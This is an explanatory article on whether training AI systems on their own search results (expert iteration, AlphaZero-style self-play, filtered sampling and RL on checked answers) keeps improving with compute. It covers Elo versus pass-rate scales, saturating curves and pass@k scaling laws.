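# Does Training AI on Its Own Search Results Keep Paying Off? The Scaling Evidence

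## How search and distillation form a loop, and what would count as a ceiling

A search-and-distil loop trains an AI system on answers it found by searching. Search means using compute (arithmetic operations) while answering, such as by looking ahead through possible moves in a game, or writing many solutions to a problem and keeping the best. It usually gives a better answer than the model's first guess, but it is slow, and the benefit lasts only as long as the search. Distillation makes the benefit last by training a model to produce directly what a stronger process produced. In this loop, the stronger process is the same model plus search. The improved model gives the next search a better start, and the cycle repeats.

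Go and chess programs reached superhuman strength this way in 2017, and language model developers now use versions of the loop for mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether the gains will follow a predictable law as compute grows or level off.

### One turn of the loop

As a made-up example, suppose a board game position has three legal moves, and a neural network gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. A tree search then simulates sequences of moves and replies, and estimates who stands better at the end of each. It starts with the moves the network gave high probabilities, but directs more of the later simulations to moves that turn out well. If the search has tried A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times after 100 simulations, the new probabilities are 20%, 70% and 10%.

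Training now shifts the network's first guess towards the search's numbers. Cross-entropy is the usual measure of the mismatch, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the search's probability for move $a$ and $p(a)$ is the network's. In the example it is 1.18 before training, and it would fall to its lowest possible value, 0.80, if the network matched the search exactly. The next search starts from B and can use most of its 100 simulations to explore what happens after B, so it may find a refutation that the earlier search never reached.

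Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this procedure expert iteration. The search is the "expert" and the network its "apprentice". As an algorithm:

1. Start with an apprentice network.
2. Collect a set of positions $\mathcal{D}_k$, for instance from games that the current apprentice plays against itself.
3. In each position $s$, run a search guided by the apprentice. Record the search's move probabilities $\pi_k^E(\cdot\mid s)$ and, optionally, an estimate $\hat v_k(s)$ of how the game will end.
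4. Train the next apprentice on those records.
5. Return to step 2 with the new apprentice.

For step 4, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the loss in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\phi)=\sum_{s\in\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\ell_\pi\big(F^\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi^E_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\lambda_v\,\ell_v\big(F^v_\phi(s),\,\hat v_k(s)\big)\Big]$$

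$\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, $F^\pi_\phi$ for its move probabilities and $F^v_\phi$ for its estimate of the outcome. The first term penalises moves that differ from the search's, the second penalises wrong estimates, and $\lambda_v$ sets the balance between them. Anthony and colleagues tried two versions of the first term. One trains the network to imitate only the move the search finally chose. The other trains it to imitate the full set of visit shares, as in the example above, which preserves the information that two moves were nearly equal.

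How much a round achieves depends on how far the expert outplays the apprentice, which caps what the new apprentice can learn in that round, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. Progress can therefore stall because the search stops finding better moves or because the network cannot learn the moves the search finds. In the board game Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. An unguided search with twice the budget won only 56%.

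*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, an older family of methods that alternate between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. Expert iteration takes an unusually large improvement step, looking several moves ahead instead of one.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights and no human games. The program played against itself and ran 1,600 simulations for each move, about 0.4 seconds of thinking. The rules of Go decided who had won. Training then minimised

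$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual winner (+1 or −1), $v$ the network's prediction of the winner, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search's move probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's. The last term discourages large weights. A first run of three days produced 4.9 million games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which used the same loss for chess, shogi and Go and allowed for draws. It also dropped a safeguard from AlphaGo Zero, where a new network generated training games only after beating the best earlier one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero instead kept a single network and updated it continually.

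### The same loop in a language model

A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, while a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model and gave it up. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the space of possible texts was too large, and a network that could judge half-finished solutions was too hard to train. *DeepSearch* (2025) showed that tree search is possible for language models by building it into the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the common, simpler method is to sample many complete solutions, check them, and train on those that pass.

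Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran this loop on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Each round had two steps. The current model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a checker gave each solution a reward $r$ of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. The researchers then trained a model to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

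where $x$ is a problem, $y$ a sampled solution and $\mathcal{D}_i$ the solutions from round $i$. Wrong solutions have $r=0$ and drop out. In every round they trained the original model afresh on the new solutions, instead of training the latest model further, because this kept it from drifting too far towards one kind of task.

The formula is the cross-entropy from the board-game example, but the target is the model's own distribution of answers with the wrong ones removed, instead of the visit shares. If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts, it trains only on the attempts that succeeded. Singh and colleagues compare their method to expert iteration, with random sampling replacing the tree search.

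Reinforcement learning on checked answers looks like a different technique, since it has no separate stages of collecting and imitating. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show how close it is. In all the methods they analyse, the model samples $M$ answers, a checker labels them, and the model's parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{M}\big(w_1g_1+\dots+w_Mg_M\big),\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

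Here $g_i$ is the change of parameters that most raises the probability of answer $y_i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is an ordinary imitation step, except that each answer has a weight $w_i$. The methods differ only in their weights. Each choice of weights trains the model to raise some increasing function of $p$, its chance of answering correctly. For REINFORCE, the classic algorithm, the function is $p$ itself. For training on filtered samples, the function is close to $\log p$. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each answer with the average of its group, and its function is close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

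In practice, the methods differ in how much weight they give difficult problems. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the slope of $\log p$ is 50 times as steep as for one it solves half the time. The slope of GRPO's function is about 5 times as steep, and REINFORCE's is the same for both problems. All three methods have the same optimum, a model that always answers correctly. Davis and Recht stress that all three also need at least one correct answer to learn from, whether the model samples it or someone supplies it.

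There is a formal bridge to tree search as well. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution of

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{y}}\big[\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y}-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta,\mathbf{y})\big].$$

The optimal move probabilities $\mathbf{y}$ maximize their score under the search's value estimates $\mathbf{q}$, minus a penalty for straying from the network's first guess $\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta$. The penalty weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so quadrupling the simulations about halves the weight. GRPO's objective has the same form, a reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference model.

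Reinforcement learning and filtered training still differ from distilling a tree search, and from each other. A search compares the candidate moves in every position, so a game of 200 moves yields 200 detailed targets. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a single verdict on the whole solution, without separating good steps from bad ones. Reinforcement learning samples from the newest version of the model, whereas Singh and colleagues' loop samples from the version produced by the previous round. GRPO also learns from wrong answers by lowering their probability. Filtered training discards them, which wastes information but, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out, keeps the training stable.

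Developers combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected solutions. For its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and checked them with fixed rules. It then had a trained model write candidate solutions, selected the best, and fine-tuned on those together with other text. This came to about 800,000 samples in all, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek then did more reinforcement learning.

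### What "self-distillation" refers to

Researchers use "distillation" for procedures with very different prospects. Everything described so far is self-distillation on search results, in which the model learns to imitate what it found with extra compute and the help of a checker.

Since 2025 the word has more often meant learning from a copy of oneself that has extra information. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement. One model plays two roles. As student it sees only the problem and writes a solution. As teacher it also sees something helpful, typically a reference solution, and supplies its own probabilities for each next token of the student's text. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *VASPO* (2026) writes the loss as

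$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid h_t,z)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is the problem plus the text so far, $z$ the extra information, $\bar\theta$ the teacher's parameters and $D$ a measure of the difference between two distributions. The method gives feedback on every token, which a verdict on the final answer cannot do. But somebody has to supply $z$, and hints about one problem may not help a student who must later solve other problems without them. An early relative shows another risk. The 2022 method STaR gave the model the correct answer and asked for a solution leading to it. When Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

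If $z$ is empty and teacher and student share the same parameters, the loss above is zero. That is the remaining meaning of the word, a model copying itself with no new information. The same conclusion holds for sampled text. The average training signal from a model's own unfiltered answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

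because probabilities always sum to one. A finite batch of samples adds only random drift. So the objection that a model cannot improve by training on its own output is correct for this case, and fails for the other two, where a checker, a search or a reference solution adds something that the first guess lacked.

Some search distillation is not self-distillation. Molfetta and colleagues trained separate game-playing networks, turned their search records into written reasoning and trained a language model on the text. The language model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but its improvement did not strengthen the next search because it had no part in searching.

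### The hypothesis

In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that outsiders had misread OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Gwern wrote that much of the point of such a model was "to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for its successor, once the dead ends are removed from the transcript. According to Gwern, search alone improves results quickly and then levels off, and a better model makes further search worthwhile. A company might therefore use most of its search compute for training, and users would see only the cheaper models that resulted.

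Gwern soon added the caveat that, until such training brought clear gains on tasks unlike those in the training set, it might prove a one-time trick, with a sudden jump on benchmarks and then a return to the ordinary pace. A one-time jump and sustained gains look alike for the first round or two, so telling them apart requires a series of measurements at growing levels of compute, not just one impressive successor model.

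### Four kinds of ceiling

Steady gains usually take one of two forms. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the measured quantity by another fixed factor. For example, every tenfold increase in compute might double a program's playing strength. Under a log-linear law, the same multiplication always adds a fixed number of points. If gains instead have a ceiling, the score follows a curve such as $S(C)=A-B\,C^{-k}$, where the score $S$ approaches the asymptote $A$ but never exceeds it, however large the compute $C$ becomes. A curve can flatten for different reasons.

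A ceiling of the measure comes from the test. No model can score above 100%, and two models that both reach it may differ greatly on harder questions. Rating scales can have a milder form of this problem. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the differences between players' ratings.

Under any test, the task itself would still set a ceiling on performance. Perfect play in chess, for example, probably leads to a draw, so no amount of training will produce a program that beats a perfect opponent.

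The method has reached a ceiling if its scores level off below the top score on a task that still has room for improvement. This could happen for several reasons. The model may never sample a correct answer to the remaining problems. The network may be too small to absorb what the search finds. Or it may overfit, learning the particular solutions in a finite pool instead of the skill behind them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes this weakness of filtered training, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting when their gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Gwern's one-time trick would be a ceiling of this kind.

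A developer hits a budget ceiling when the scaling law still holds but the next gain costs more than they can spend. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds five points. Adding thirty points would then take a million times the compute, so if the first training run cost $1 million, the last would cost $1 trillion at the same prices. A plot with compute on a logarithmic axis would show a straight line, with no sign of levelling off.

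A plateau counts against the loop itself only if the method causes it, and a single flat curve cannot show that. A harder test can rule out the measure. To rule out the task, researchers have to get past the plateau another way, with a larger network, a different search or new problems.

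## How the choice of measure decides whether a curve shows a ceiling

Researchers who train game programs usually report progress as a rating with no upper limit, while those who train language models report the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%. The same improvement can therefore look like a straight line in one field and a plateau in the other. Converting one scale to the other algebraically shows which plateaus disappear.

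### Elo ratings as a power law

The Elo system, which chess players use, rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts their expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain how it relates to power laws. Suppose every player has a playing strength $s$, and a player's expected score is its share of the two strengths:

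$$E_1=\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}.$$

A player three times as strong as its opponent expects to score 75%. Elo is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, $r=400\log_{10}s$. Substituting $s=10^{r/400}$ gives the formula that rating lists use:

$$E_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_2-r_1)/400}}.$$

A player with a 400-point lead has ten times the opponent's strength and an expected score of 10/11, or 91%. Predictions depend only on rating differences, because giving every player an extra 100 points multiplies all the strengths by the same factor.

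Now suppose that a program gains $c$ Elo points each time its training compute $C$ grows tenfold, so that $r=c\log_{10}C+\text{constant}$. Then

$$s=10^{r/400}\propto C^{\,c/400}.$$

A log-linear law for Elo is therefore a power law for strength, with exponent $\alpha=c/400$. If two programs differ only in compute, the expected score of the first is

$$E_1=\frac{1}{1+(C_2/C_1)^{\alpha}}.$$

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with 2× the opponent's compute | Expected score with 10× |
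|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 95% |

These exponents are realistic. Neumann and Gros measured 0.55 in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and put Hex at about 1.3. When the exponent is 1, each program's expected score equals its share of the total compute.

The two descriptions can leave opposite impressions of the same matches. With an exponent of 1, a developer could complain that every 400 Elo points take ten times as much compute as the last 400, which sounds like sharply diminishing returns. The developer could also say that doubling the compute always doubles the program's strength.

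### Translating pass rates into strength

For pass rates, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a saturating curve:

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $R$ is the pass rate after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the asymptote. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model reaches half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Far beyond the midpoint, it approaches $A-(A-R_0)(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, which has the same form as the ceiling formula in the previous section.

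To see what is growing underneath the S, write $x=(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. The gain so far and the gain still to come are

$$R-R_0=(A-R_0)\frac{x}{1+x},\qquad A-R=(A-R_0)\frac{1}{1+x},$$

and dividing one by the other leaves

$$\frac{R-R_0}{A-R}=\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}.$$

This ratio follows a pure power law and never levels off. If the model starts from nothing ($R_0=0$) and can eventually solve everything ($A=1$), the ratio becomes $R/(1-R)$, the odds of success. Solving for the pass rate gives

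$$R=\frac{C^{B}}{C^{B}+C_{\text{mid}}^{B}},$$

which is the expected-score formula again. The model has strength $C^B$, and it faces an opponent whose strength stays at $C_{\text{mid}}^B$. A fixed test is in effect an opponent that never improves.

When $B=1$, a model that passes 50% of the time at the midpoint passes 90.9% of the time with ten times the compute, 99.0% with a hundred times and 99.9% with a thousand times. The gains shrink from 41 points to 8 and then to less than 1, so a chart of the pass rate makes it look as if the model has stopped improving. But each tenfold increase in compute also multiplied the model's strength by ten, a gain of 400 Elo points.

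So an S-shaped pass rate is compatible with strength that grows as a power law without limit, if $A$ is 1. If $A$ is below 1, the ceiling remains after the change of scale, because the odds of success can never exceed $A/(1-A)$. For $A=0.65$ that limit is 1.86, which would put the model at most about 108 Elo points above the test, however much compute it gets.

Even then, the cause may be the benchmark rather than the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The fair comparison is therefore between $A$ and the highest score the test permits. Similarly, $R_0$ need not be zero, since guessing on questions with four options gives about 25%. An average score also doesn't show how the remaining failures are distributed. $A=0.65$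 could describe a model that never solves 35% of the problems, or one that fails 35% of the time on every problem.

Ho and colleagues used the link between pass rates and strength to build a scale with no upper end. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a_b(\theta_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ depends on how widely the difficulty of its problems varies. Apart from the constants, this is the Elo formula with benchmarks as some of the players. When the best models reach the top of an easy benchmark, harder ones still separate them. On the combined scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line, while individual benchmarks saturated one after another. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March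 2023 stands at 1.60 and its GPT-5 at 2.65.

This is good evidence that many benchmark plateaus come from the measure. But it is weak evidence about the search-and-distil loop, because those models improved for many reasons at once. The main formula also assumes that every benchmark has a top score of 100% ($A=1$), so it can't be used to test that assumption. Because $a_b$ varies between benchmarks, the steepness $B$ of a pass-rate curve depends on the test as well as the model. A test that mixes very easy and very hard problems will produce a gentle slope even if the model is improving fast.

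### Why short runs cannot settle the question

Finding out whether $A$ is below 1 takes data from near the plateau, which is also the most expensive data to collect. Consider a made-up training run with $R_0=0.2$, $A=0.65$, $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10$, in any unit of compute. At its midpoint the pass rate is 42.5%, and the slope there is $B(A-R_0)/4=0.1125$ for each unit of $\ln C$, or about 26 points per tenfold compute. The straight line that touches the curve at that point is

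$$L(C)=0.425+0.1125\,\ln(C/10).$$

The table compares it with the true curve and also includes a saturating curve with no ceiling below 100% ($R_0=0.2$, $A=1$, $B=0.7$, $C_{\text{mid}}=38.5$).

| Compute $C$ | Saturating, $A=0.65$ | Straight line | Saturating, $A=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.0% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 40 | 56.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
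| 100 | 60.9% | 68.4% | 72.9% |
| 1,000 | 64.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% |

Between $C=5$ and $C=20$, the line stays within half a point of the true curve. At $C=1{,}000$ it is 30 points too high, and shortly after $C=1{,}650$ it passes 100%, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve avoids that problem but can still mislead. The version with $A=1$ differs from the true curve by only about a point up to $C=20$, then climbs past 90%. Measuring a pass rate of 50% with 1,000 independent attempts gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so noise would hide the early difference.

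The line fits so well because the S-curve is almost straight around its midpoint, where its bend changes direction. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) derives the log-linear law this way, as a first-order approximation to the saturating curve. According to its appendix, fitting the full curve requires runs long enough to show both the transition and the plateau, and slopes measured very early or close to saturation are too small. So a slope may fall only because the run has moved further along the S-curve, and two runs with different slopes may be at different stages of the same kind of curve.

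Real runs have the same problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that lines and S-curves were nearly indistinguishable on two training runs. One run then stayed closer to the line, while the other levelled off. The choice of curve can matter as much as the length of the run. In one case, Khatri and colleagues predicted an asymptote of 1.0 with a power-law fit and 0.645 with the saturating curve, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

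More measurements help to distinguish a line from a curve. The benchmark *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks AI agents as they learn from an environment over 12 hours. For all five models, a saturating curve fitted average progress across the 134 tasks much better than a log-linear line, and curves fitted to the early hours predicted the rest. The fit improved as the average included more tasks. But any score with a maximum must eventually level off, so the better fit of the saturating curve is weak evidence that the method itself has a ceiling.

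### Finding a usable scale in video games

Board games have a natural scale of skill because programs can play each other, but most tasks have no such scale. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, illustrate the difficulty with StarPilot, a shooting game in which the player earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent must learn to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but it then needs little extra skill to reach 15 or 20. This scoring makes the learning curve uneven, so a flat stretch doesn't necessarily mean that learning has slowed.

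Hilton and colleagues measured performance in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the smallest amount of compute with which any model in the same family reaches the same average score. If averaging 15 points takes at least $10^{16}$ operations, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of $10^{16}$. This measure makes learning curves smooth, and the researchers used it to work out how large a network to train with a given amount of compute. But it cannot reveal a ceiling, because the best agent at each level of compute lies on a straight line by definition, and the measure is undefined for scores that no model in the family has reached.

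In two games they also found scales that did not depend on this definition. An agent in CoinRun either collects a coin or fails, so its performance can be measured as a pass rate. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with exponent −0.40 on easy levels and −0.48 on hard ones. Inverting this ratio gives the odds formula from above with $A=1$. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of success by about 2.5 on easy levels and 3 on hard ones, equivalent to 160 and 192 Elo points. With that increase, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time on easy levels would succeed roughly 96% of the time.

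The other game was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, which Hilton and colleagues measured with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The power law held at first but stopped fitting at high ratings. They suspected that the family of models had a maximum attainable skill, but had too little data at high skill levels to justify adding a maximum to the formula. The Dota result qualifies the algebra by showing that an open-ended scale does not guarantee a straight line. When ratings bend on a scale with no upper limit, the cause must be the task or the method rather than the scale.

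Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, returned to the problem at Google DeepMind in October 2026. They applied Elo to games for a single player, by turning the results into a tournament:

1. Set aside 1,024 levels of the game, and let every trained agent play them.
2. For each pair of agents, count a win on a level for the one with the higher score, and half a win each if they tie.
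3. Fit strengths to all the win rates, and convert them to Elo with a randomly acting agent at zero.

They did this for StarPilot and for Craftax, an open-ended game in which the player fights enemies and enters a dungeon. For each compute budget, they trained networks of several sizes and estimated the best result. They then fitted a log-linear law over budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and tested it at 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

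| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Equivalent exponent for strength | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10× compute: predicted Elo | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| 10× compute: actual Elo | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| 100× compute: predicted Elo | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| 100× compute: actual Elo | 1,312 | 2,186 |

Average scores predicted larger runs much less well. In StarPilot, a log-linear law for the average score fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller runs.

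The Elo predictions were impressively close at 100 times the compute, and the largest Craftax run set a record of 54.0% on that benchmark, up from a best published result of 20.6%. With 10 times the compute, one prediction was too high and the other too low, but with 100 times, both were about 80 points too high, enough for the predicted agent to score 61% against the real one. Craftax agents of the size that the scaling law recommended gained only 123 points over the last tenfold increase in compute, about half of what the law implied. The curve may be starting to bend, or the recommended size may no longer have been the best, which the largest test can't rule out because it used only one size per game. Finding out would require trying several sizes at that budget or training for longer still.

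The tournament counts which agent scored higher on a level and ignores the margin. If one agent always scored 32 points and another always scored 31, the first would win every match, and its Elo lead would be as large as the fitting method allowed. Elo could therefore keep rising while the scores barely moved. A ceiling in the task would still show, because two agents that reached the maximum on every level would tie all their matches and have equal ratings. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Elo ratings are meaningful only within the group of agents compared and give a user little information about what an agent can do.

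Craftax also produced a reversal that the overall trend hides. A larger network beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, lost to it at $3\times10^{14}$, and won again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the game's rules. Agents first learn to fight, which earns rewards. They later discover that entering the dungeon earns more, and they stop fighting because they can enter the first level without it. An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a larger network to hold both. The smaller network then has the advantage, because it uses less compute per step and can practise more on the same budget. The changes in the success rates for the two skills were consistent with this explanation.

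From this they argue that arbitrary environments need not follow a scaling law. How one source of reward interferes with learning from another depends on the environment and the algorithm, and a trend that is smooth over many orders of magnitude can reverse over some ranges within it. One reversal in one game is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it does show that a law fitted over a narrow range can be wrong for reasons unrelated to any ceiling.

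Both studies used reinforcement learning without search, so their agents had no stronger expert to imitate. The results are evidence about how to measure progress and how learning from rewards scales, but not about what happens when search and distillation strengthen each other.

### When the measure changes the conclusion

For some questions, no measure is neutral. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the richest ones. In their model, everyone benefits from better hardware and algorithms, which multiply the effective compute of a fixed budget by a factor $a$ each year. Frontier developers also spend more every year, so theirs grows by a larger factor $b$. If $P(C)$ is the performance that compute $C$ buys, the gap after $t$ years is

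$$P(b^tC_0)-P(a^tC_0).$$

They prove that this gap shrinks to zero for any measure with an upper bound, even though the gap in compute grows exponentially. For unbounded measures that meet a mild growth condition, this gap shrinks to zero only if $P$ grows more slowly than $\log\log C$. A log-linear law grows much faster than that, so the gap persists.

Fogelson and colleagues use illustrative yearly growth factors of 1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for frontier spending. Suppose that a frontier developer benefits from all three, while a developer with a fixed budget benefits only from the first two. Suppose also that strength is proportional to effective compute and that both developers start with a 50% pass rate on some test. After one year the frontier model leads by 13 percentage points, 92% to 79%. After five years both models pass almost every time and the lead is about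 0.1 points, so the fixed-budget model appears to have caught up. But the Elo gap grows from 191 to 954 points over the same period, and in the fifth year the frontier model would take more than 99% of the points in a match between the two.

The same ambiguity affects a popular measure of progress, the length of task that an AI system can complete. If a task has $n$ independent steps and each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the system completes the task with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises success on a ten-step task from 90% to 99%, and raises the length of task that the system completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. The improvement is therefore much larger for someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project than for someone who only needs ten-step tasks.

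Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a measure by what matters in practice. If the goal is to beat the world chess champion, any phone can now do it, so the strength of the best engine no longer matters. Similarly, if the danger is that a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds little to it, and cheaper models will eventually be able to do the same. Restricting a rival's access to computer chips then only delays the danger. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, a lead may stay valuable however capable both sides become.

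Their theorem also applies to a method with a true ceiling. If training could never raise a model's odds of success above some limit, the model's strength and Elo would be bounded too, and developers using the same method on smaller budgets would approach the leaders on all of these scales.

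## The search step: how results improve with more attempts, and how the checker limits them

Search supplies useful training data only while it finds answers better than the model's first guess. The simplest way to measure how long that lasts is to have one fixed model attempt the same problems many times and calculate the share it solves at least once. For $k$ attempts per problem, this share is called pass@k, or coverage. Because one correct attempt is enough, coverage is also the share of problems the search would solve with a perfect checker.

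### Thousands of attempts at each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran this experiment on five benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 attempts per problem on the first four and 250 on the last. If $C$ of the $N$ attempts at a problem succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts contains a success is

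$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems.

Coverage rose on every benchmark. With 250 attempts, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 56% of the software bugs, up from 15.9% with one. The best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. On MATH, a very small model from the Pythia family, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57%, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

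Most of the curves followed the law

$$\text{pass@}k\approx\exp(-a\,k^{-b}),$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$ for each model and benchmark. The fit was poor in some cases, most visibly on the formal proofs. Models of the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. A better model therefore needed a roughly constant fraction of the attempts that a weaker one needed for the same coverage. For the search-and-distil loop this is encouraging: if a round of training shifts the curve by a factor of ten, the next search gets for 1,000 attempts what previously took 10,000.

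### Where the power law comes from

The power law at first seems surprising, because repeated attempts at a single problem should give an exponential. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls much faster than any power of $k$. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential on individual problems and traced the power law to how success rates vary across the problems in a benchmark.

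Suppose that the density of success rates near zero is $f(p)\approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k\approx e^{-kp}$, and only problems with small $p$ remain unsolved, so the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp\;\approx\;C\int_0^\infty p^{\,b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp\;=\;C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{\,b-1}e^{-u}\,du\;=\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

Substituting $u=kp$ in the middle step leaves a constant integral, the gamma function $\Gamma(b)$. When failures are rare, $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ is almost equal to the failure rate, which gives Brown and colleagues' formula. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent $b$ requires this density near zero.

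After $k$ attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate of about $1/k$ or less. The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. The table compares the failure rate on one problem with the average failure rates on two made-up benchmarks. The first benchmark has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 ($b=1$), and the second has more problems with success rates near zero ($b=0.5$).

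| Attempts | One problem, $p=10\%$ | Benchmark, $b=1$ | Benchmark, $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |

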